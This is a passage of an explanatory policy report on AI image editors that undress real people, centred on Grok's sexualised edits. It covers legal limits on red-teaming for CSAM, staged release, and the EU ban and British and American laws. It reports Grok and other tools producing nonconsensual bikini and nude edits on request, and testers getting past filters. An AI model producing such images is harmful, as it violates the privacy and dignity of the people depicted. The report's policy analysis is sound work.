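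*Position*, by Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026) at the charity Thorn and Carnegie Mellon University, describes who may hold or generate CSAM, mostly from an American perspective. Developers can use hashes of known CSAM but generally can't hold or train on the material, and may not generate it. Reporting hotlines can hold it but can't generate it. Only law enforcement may do both, and police forces may lack the money or expertise to test image models. The paper reports that developers either test harmless substitutes or avoid such testing altogether.

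Some American states have tried to protect testers. Arkansas exempts adversarial testing from its law on possessing CSAM, but the exemption gives no protection against stricter federal law, according to Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*. Riana Pfefferkorn told the publication that red-teamers work "with one hand tied behind their backs", while abusers do not. She wants Congress to pass a narrow exemption.

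#### What companies can test lawfully

Researchers can use harmless substitutes for CSAM to study how a model behaves. Kale and colleagues trained image models on pictures of blond people and pictures of people wearing glasses, but none of blond people wearing glasses. The models could still draw blond people in glasses. A model could presumably combine children and nudity in the same way, so finding no CSAM in the training data doesn't prove that the model can't produce it. Mai and colleagues point out that it's still unclear whether results like this carry over reliably to real CSAM.

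An image editor's filters are easier to test than its underlying model. If the company bans sexual edits of everyone, it can test the ban on photographs of adult volunteers, and the ban should also protect children because it doesn't depend on age. The company can separately use ordinary photographs of children, with their parents' permission, and harmless requests to check whether the system recognises children. Neither test involves asking for an illegal image, but the system may produce one by accident, so the company needs a procedure for reporting it. The Technology Coalition has created a template for these reports so that the authorities can distinguish testing from criminal activity.

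The legal limit on testing explains very little of what went wrong with Grok, because most of the people in its sexualised pictures appeared to be adults. xAI could lawfully have tested bikini edits of its own consenting employees at any time.

#### Britain's plan for authorised testers

Testers in Britain face a similar risk. In November 2025 the House of Lords heard that people who create illegal images during testing could face prosecution, according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025). The government had announced that month that it would let technology firms and child safety charities run these tests before a model's release. BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* quotes technology secretary Liz Kendall as saying this would "ensure AI systems can be made safe at the source".

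The plan also covers adults. *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies* (Hanson, 2025) describes a defence to specified offences involving CSAM, extreme pornography and NCII, only for people authorised by the Secretary of State. NCII matters here because making an intimate picture of an adult without consent is also an offence in England and Wales. A tester working with willing volunteers doesn't need the defence, but an investigator might need it to examine a tool trained on a particular victim.

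Authorised testers would also be able to hold image generators that offenders had built to make CSAM, according to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet*. This places a lot of trust in a company or charity. In a policy paper, the government kept the option of making it a crime, punishable by a fine, for testers to break their safety conditions.

Mai and colleagues report that Parliament passed the defence as section 111 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026, but that it wasn't yet in operation as of November 2026. The United States has no equivalent.

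### Can testers foresee what a crowd will do?

xAI could object that testing measures how a tool responds to one person, whereas the harm in January came from a crowd. Strangers copied one another, and the company's owner joined in. No red team could have put a date on that.

This is true, but the company didn't need a date to decide whether to launch. A test showing that Grok undresses volunteers in photos on request is a reason to delay, however many people will use the feature. Demand was also easy to expect, since nudification sites had attracted 24 million visitors in a single month of 2023. The objection better explains why xAI misjudged the size of the problem than why it released the feature.

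Staged release is the best way to handle the faults that remain after a good test. A company opens the feature to a small share of users, reviews what they make, and expands access only if the results stay within a limit it set in advance.

xAI released Grok's image tools in steps, often to subscribers first, but it isn't known to have made any step depend on the results of the one before. OpenAI came closer to doing so with DALL-E 2, which it tried out on invited testers before opening it to the public. A trial should use a random sample of ordinary accounts, though, because invited artists won't use the tool the way a bored stranger would. OpenAI has since become less cautious about this, or more confident. The Next Web reports that Images 2.5 went to ChatGPT users on every tier at launch.

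#### How a trial might have worked on X

@Grok posted about 312,000 images in the nine days before 31 December, or roughly 35,000 a day. A trial with 1% of users would have produced around 350 images a day, few enough for one person to review them all. If 53% showed people in minimal attire, as in AI Forensics' sample, the reviewer would have seen more than 180 such images on the first day.

The real number might have been lower, because people joined in after seeing other people's results in the same threads, and 1% of users may be too few to start such a trend. A trial can therefore show little misuse even if a surge follows the full launch.

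An automatic cutoff could deal with that. Suppose software checked a random 200 of @Grok's edits each hour and suspended all edits of people if more than ten revealed more of someone's body than the original did. If the normal share were 2%, it would suspend edits by mistake about once every 16 days. During the surge, about 41% of images were sexualised pictures of women, so the sample would have contained around 80 of them. @Grok was posting about 20,000 images an hour by then, so roughly 8,000 sexualised pictures of women would have got through in an hour, compared with the 1.8 million that Conger and colleagues estimated over nine days.

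False alarms would annoy people who wanted a new haircut or a different background, but they could wait an hour or two for someone to check. The brake would also depend on software to compare skin in the two pictures, and the accuracy of that software is still unknown.

Outside researchers can help with monitoring, but Mai and colleagues point out that there is no central body for reporting weaknesses in image generators, while computer security has had one for decades. Reporting a weakness privately to the company also works only if the company wants to fix it. A developer of nudification apps would instead learn from the report how to avoid detection.

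Staged release can harm people who never joined the trial, because users in the first 1% can edit photographs of women who haven't agreed to the terms. A company should therefore run the volunteer test first, and during the trial it should keep edited pictures of people out of public threads until someone has reviewed them.

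## Do the new laws apply before launch or only after harm?

The European Union's new ban applies as soon as a company releases an image tool, even if no one has misused it. British and American laws mostly apply only after someone has made or shared a nonconsensual sexual image or a platform has failed to remove one. But the EU ban covers only nudity and sexual acts, so it doesn't cover most of the bikini edits that Grok's users requested.

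The table sorts the main laws on sexual images of adults by what triggers them. Making or sharing CSAM was already a crime in all three places.

| Trigger | European Union | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplying a tool | Banned since 2 December 2026 if the tool is meant for NCII or lacks adequate safeguards | The government announced a plan in January 2026 to make supplying nudification tools a crime | California can sue companies that recklessly help to distribute sexual deepfakes |
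| Making a picture | The same ban covers professional users | A crime in England and Wales | The TAKE IT DOWN Act doesn't cover it |
| Sharing a picture | National laws apply, and a directive takes effect in 2027 | A crime | A federal crime under the TAKE IT DOWN Act |
| Failing to remove a picture | No fixed deadline | 48 hours | 48 hours, since May 2026 |

### What the EU ban covers

The EU's ban on nudification apps was added late to a bill meant to simplify the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission's original proposal, from November 2025, contained no such ban, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The Council, which represents national governments, and the European Parliament each added a version in 2026, after the Grok scandal. *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* (Radel-Cormann, 2026) reports that the Council approved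 the final text on 29 June. The ban took effect on 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). That was 343 days after Musk announced Grok's image editing on Christmas Eve 2025.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) adds two entries to the AI Act's list of prohibited practices. One covers realistic pictures, video or audio that show an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. The other covers CSAM.

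Both entries ban companies from putting an AI system on the EU market if its purpose is to produce such material. This ban covers nudification apps. Companies also may not release a general tool if its design makes such material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and they have no reasonable and adequate safeguards. The outcome counts only if users can get it without significant technical modification.

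So a general editor with weak safeguards can be illegal on the day of its release. Grok's editor would probably have failed this test in December 2025. Journalists had been reporting undressing requests since May, so the outcome was foreseeable. The Verge also got a full "nudify" edit from a free account even after the first paywall. But the technology remains legal. Sadia Berdaï of Luxembourg's data protection authority calls the measure "not a strict prohibition" in Soares (2026), *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers, but Enforcement Remains Unclear*.

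The regulation's preamble lists safeguards companies could use, such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, and filtering requests and results. OpenAI had already described most of these in March 2025. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the forbidden images. A company also has to correct misuse it observes or people report, including ways around its filters.

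The regulation sets no numerical threshold for "sufficiently". OpenAI's Images 2.5 produced violating pictures for 0.52% of hostile sexual prompts. A regulator might accept that as rare, or might object that someone who makes 200 independent attempts has about a 65% chance of getting at least one such picture. The Commission is taking comments on its draft guidelines for the bans until 8 January 2027, so companies had to comply before they had final guidance.

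The rule for users is narrower and applies only to someone who uses a tool for the purpose of making the forbidden material, so generating a nude by accident doesn't break it. Soares writes that the law bars users from creating such pictures intentionally, but the AI Act's definition of a user, or "deployer", excludes personal, non-professional activity. So a man who uses a tool to make a nude image of a classmate for his own amusement seems to fall outside the ban, and prosecutors would have to rely on criminal law. A separate EU directive requires member states to criminalise such images from 2027, according to Tech Policy Press's *EU moves to regulate AI nudification but key challenges remain*.

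### Most bikini edits are outside the EU ban

The preamble defines intimate parts as the genitals, pubic area, anus, exposed buttocks, and exposed female breasts, nipples or areolae. It expressly excludes realistic, partly nude pictures that don't reveal these parts. Editing a photograph of a stranger to show them in an ordinary bikini therefore doesn't break this ban, although it may break privacy law. If the bikini were transparent, the edit would probably break the ban.

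This excludes a large but unknown share of the pictures that led to the ban, because the estimate of 3 million includes people in swimwear. The 74 sexualised pictures that Reuters' reporters got from Grok in January probably wouldn't prove a breach, because none showed nudity or explicit sex acts. WIRED's bikini edits from ChatGPT and Gemini probably wouldn't either. Soares mentions AI-made pictures of the Italian prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, in lingerie, which put the issue back in the headlines shortly before Parliament's vote, but the law that Parliament passed probably doesn't cover them.

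Lawmakers had a reason to limit the ban to nudity, since a ban on all revealing edits could also prohibit the virtual try-on tools of clothing shops. The preamble lists try-on applications as lawful when they don't expose intimate parts. Lawmakers could have required consent whenever an edit reveals more of a person's body than the original did. That would have protected the women in the Grok threads, but a swimwear shop would have needed proof that each customer had uploaded her own photograph.

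In one situation, whether the regulation allows an edit depends on the original picture. If the original already shows intimate parts, a tool may change the background or brightness, provided it doesn't expose them further or alter a sexual act. This exemption doesn't apply to CSAM. Software that enforces the rule has to compare the two pictures, a check that OpenAI, Google and xAI don't list among their controls.

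### Who enforces the EU ban?

The maximum fine is €35 million or, for a company, 7% of worldwide annual turnover (The Brussels Times, *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*, 2026). For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, 7% would be €1.4 billion.

TechCentral.ie's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* reports that the primary enforcers are national market surveillance authorities, which check that products are safe and lawful. That is true for a typical nudification app from a small developer, but not for Grok, because the regulation gives the AI Office, part of the European Commission, sole responsibility for AI systems built into very large platforms such as X. The AI Office also supervises AI systems when the same company or group develops both the system and the general-purpose model it runs on.

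The AI Office can act without a victim's complaint. It can demand information, inspect offices, and order a company to provide access to an AI system and keep its documents. Before it finds a breach, it must send the company its preliminary findings. It can then order changes and impose a fine. If the company ignores an order, the AI Office can charge up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay, or about €2.7 million a day for the company in the example. Canada's Privacy Commissioner had no comparable power when xAI and X Corp. refused to suspend Grok Imagine.

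Two rules could slow down an AI Act case against Grok. When an AI system is part of a very large platform, officials are supposed to start with the platform's risk assessments under the Digital Services Act (DSA), and Vergnolle found that X's reports never mentioned Grok. Officials also need the company's agreement to use evidence from a DSA investigation in an AI Act case. The Commission has been investigating Grok under the DSA since January, so it may have to ask for some records twice.

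Soares reported in June that many national authorities still lacked the legal powers to enforce the ban.

### The Commission's requests to Apple, Google and Meta

On 2 December, the day the ban took effect, the Commission sent requests for information to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta. It asked whether nudification apps were available or spreading through their services and whether the companies had assessed the risk of fuelling gender-based violence. It also asked how they stop users, including minors, from downloading illegal apps. *Regulamentul UE privind inteligența artificială interzice aplicațiile de „nudificare” neconsensuală*, a Romanian report on the announcement, says the Commission started there because app stores are often the main way people reach these apps, and search engines are another.

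Such requests can lead to formal investigations and fines, but they don't mean that a company has broken the law, as Axadle Times notes.

Starting with the app stores is sensible, since Apple's private threat to remove Grok seems to have produced some changes. However, the Commission sent these requests under the DSA, an older law that it could have used this way before the ban. The Commission isn't known to have opened a case against any developer under the new ban that day.

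### Britain: the maker, the tool and the platform

In England and Wales, making an intimate fake of an adult without consent is a crime even if the maker never shows it to anyone. The law defines an intimate picture more broadly than the EU ban does, because it includes people whose intimate parts are covered only by underwear. The offence applies only once the picture exists, and it punishes the user rather than the company that supplied the tool.

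Liz Kendall's plan to criminalise the supply of nudification tools was meant to fill that gap. Whether the offence would cover a general image editor depends on its wording. An offence limited to tools designed to undress people would cover a nudification app but probably not Grok, because xAI could say it had designed an ordinary photo editor. The EU avoids this problem by also judging general tools on their safeguards.

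On 9 September, Ofcom (2026) warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes. The measures use hash matching to detect known intimate images, which can stop a leaked photograph or an old fake from being reposted but can't detect new images.

*Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) reports that Britain also now requires the removal of AI-made NCII within 48 hours, while EU law sets no fixed deadline.

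### The United States: 48 hours after a request

The TAKE IT DOWN Act punishes publication and, since May 2026, has also required platforms to remove a picture within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown and to make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, enforces the removal duty. Like the EU ban, the act applies to images of uncovered intimate parts or sexual conduct, so a woman can't use it to get an ordinary bikini edit removed.

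A 48-hour limit would have been slow against @Grok, which was posting about 20,000 images an hour in early January, or roughly 960,000 in 48 hours. Each woman would have had to find her picture and send a request, then start again if a stranger made a slightly different edit from the same photograph.

Shultz and colleagues criticise EU law because it, too, depends on victims to find the pictures. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found 50 members who were depicted in or associated with deepfake pornography, 46 of them women. By their count, that is about one in six women members, but the figure includes several kinds of exposure. They found live manipulated pictures of only eight members, all women. For 22 members, they found a page that put the person's biography or portrait beside a link to an undressing tool. A removal rule does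 little about such a page, because the picture may not exist yet.

California's AB 621 comes closer to regulating supply because it also covers hosts, payment companies and others whose services keep a deepfake pornography site running. Such a company is presumed liable if it doesn't stop serving the site within 30 days of receiving evidence about it. This gives payment companies a strong reason to drop a nudification site, but only after somebody has found the site and sent them the evidence.

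### A new editor with no block on undressing

Suppose a company releases a general image editor today in Europe, Britain and the United States. The editor runs on the company's own servers and general-purpose model, returns each picture privately to the user, and edits photos to make people appear undressed on request.

| Authority | What it could do on the first day | What has to come first for further action |
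|---|---|---|
| EU's AI Office | Test the editor, demand records and open an investigation | Preliminary findings, before an order or a fine |
| European Commission, under the DSA | Ask app stores and search engines how they deal with the editor | Evidence that those services failed to reduce the risk |
| Ofcom | Very little, because the Online Safety Act has gaps for standalone tools | Illegal pictures on a platform that it regulates |
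| Police in England and Wales | Nothing, until somebody makes a picture | A user who makes or shares a fake |
| US Federal Trade Commission | Nothing under the TAKE IT DOWN Act | A platform that ignores a valid removal request |
| California's public prosecutors | Probably nothing beyond a warning | Distribution of fakes, with reckless help from the company |

Only the EU could treat the launch itself as a breach. Staff at the AI Office could send the image editor 20 plainly worded requests, using photographs of consenting adult volunteers, and have good grounds for an investigation the same day. The Brussels Times reports that private individuals and organisations can also file a complaint or go directly to court, without waiting for the AI Office.

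Still, the company doesn't need permission to launch. Companies must comply with the EU ban before release, but officials check only afterwards, when they or somebody else tries the product. If nobody does, an illegal editor could stay online for months.

If the company blocks nudity but allows bikinis, the AI Office would probably have no case under the ban, but a British user who made an image of a colleague in underwear might still be committing a crime.

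Some duties apply before launch if the editor is part of a social network. The DSA requires a very large platform to assess the risks of a new feature before launching it, as Tech Policy Press explains, and British law has a similar rule for significant changes to a service. Both duties already existed when X added its "Edit Image" button in December 2025.

### Did Europe need a new law or better enforcement?

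Vergnolle doubts that adding legal provisions is better than vigorously enforcing the ones Europe already has. The Grok case is good evidence for her view, because X left Grok out of three annual reports and nobody is known to have made it correct them before the scandal. Companies could likewise ignore a ban that the EU fails to enforce.

Supporters of the ban reply that the old rules left a gap. Michael McNamara, one of the two members who led the European Parliament's work on the bill, told Euronews (2026) that people had perceived a "lacuna" in the law on deepfakes. In *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus*, a paper from the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) support the ban because the DSA and similar rules mainly deal with how such pictures spread on platforms. Tech Policy Press adds that some nudification apps fall outside the services the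 DSA covers.

Both sides are right about different products. For @Grok and the chatbot inside X, the DSA probably gave the Commission enough power, and faster enforcement would have helped more than a new law. For a standalone app or website, the DSA lets officials put pressure on the app stores and search engines that lead people to it, but does not let them act directly against the developer, which the AI Act now does.

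*AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by the European digital rights network EDRi, accepts that the harm is real but objects that lawmakers rushed the bans and used the wrong process. The AI Act already had a procedure for reviewing its list of prohibited practices. The timing partly supports this objection, because the EU's data protection authorities gave their joint opinion on the bill on 20 January 2026, before the Council and Parliament had added the bans. But a slower process would have delayed the only one of these laws that makes it illegal to launch a general image editor without adequate safeguards.

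### Lawful expression and consent

To limit the effect on free expression, the ban on NCII doesn't cover cartoons, physically impossible bodies, pictures of invented people, or artistic nudes that don't realistically show an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual acts. Doctors can use AI-made nude images with a patient's consent, or without it in an emergency.

Satire gets less protection. The person's face, voice or body has to be realistic for the ban to apply, but the scene around them can be absurd. A photorealistic nude of a president riding a dragon would be banned, but a crude caricature wouldn't. That loss seems acceptable, because a satirist can make nearly any point about a politician without showing them naked.

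Overcautious filters are a bigger risk to lawful expression. A company that can be fined 7% of turnover for letting too much through, but not penalized for refusing too much, will probably block some lawful art and medical pictures. The requirement that safeguards be only "reasonable and adequate" reduces that pressure, but companies can't know by how much until the final guidelines appear or a court decides a case.

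Other critics want the ban to cover more. Silvia Semenzin, who researches digital violence, gave Soares the same example as AI Forensics, fake pictures of Muslim women without their hijabs, which the ban doesn't cover. Belén Luna Sanz, a women's and digital rights advocate, worries that victims will struggle to meet the requirement that the person shown be identifiable. Meeting it should be easy when the fake includes the victim's real face and harder when it shows only a tattoo or a bedroom that friends would recognise.

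Semenzin also thinks that whoever makes or shares a picture should have to prove consent, so that victims don't have to prove its absence. The regulation partly does this by requiring a company that sells a tool for making intimate pictures of real people to distribute it in a way that lets the company reliably collect and demonstrate those people's consent. The developer of a general editor has no such duty, and will probably find it easier to refuse all sexual edits of real people.

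### What happens to open models?

The AI Act exempts many free and open-source systems from its rules, but not from its list of prohibited practices, so a developer who offers an image editor as a download in the EU must meet the same test as a company that runs one on its own servers. A safety filter that users can switch off in a minute probably isn't enough, because switching it off isn't a significant technical modification. The open Alibaba editor that Yang and colleagues downloaded blocked none of their harmful requests, so a developer who released something similar today would take a serious legal risk.

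Developers of open models can fairly object that nobody knows how to make a safeguard that survives determined retraining. The regulation partly allows for this, since it counts only images that users can get without significant technical modification. The corrections a developer must make after learning of misuse also depend on how it released the system. A developer might therefore comply by removing explicit material from the training data and publishing a corrected version when somebody finds a simple way around the safeguards.

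As with Stable Diffusion, a corrected version doesn't change the copies people already have. Anyone who retrains an open model to undress people and publishes the result is supplying a nudification tool and falls under the ban, but officials have to find that person first, and he or she may live outside the EU. Shultz and colleagues want the rules to cover the misuse of open models and to place duties on app stores, hosts, payment providers and domain registrars, which are easier to find than an anonymous developer.
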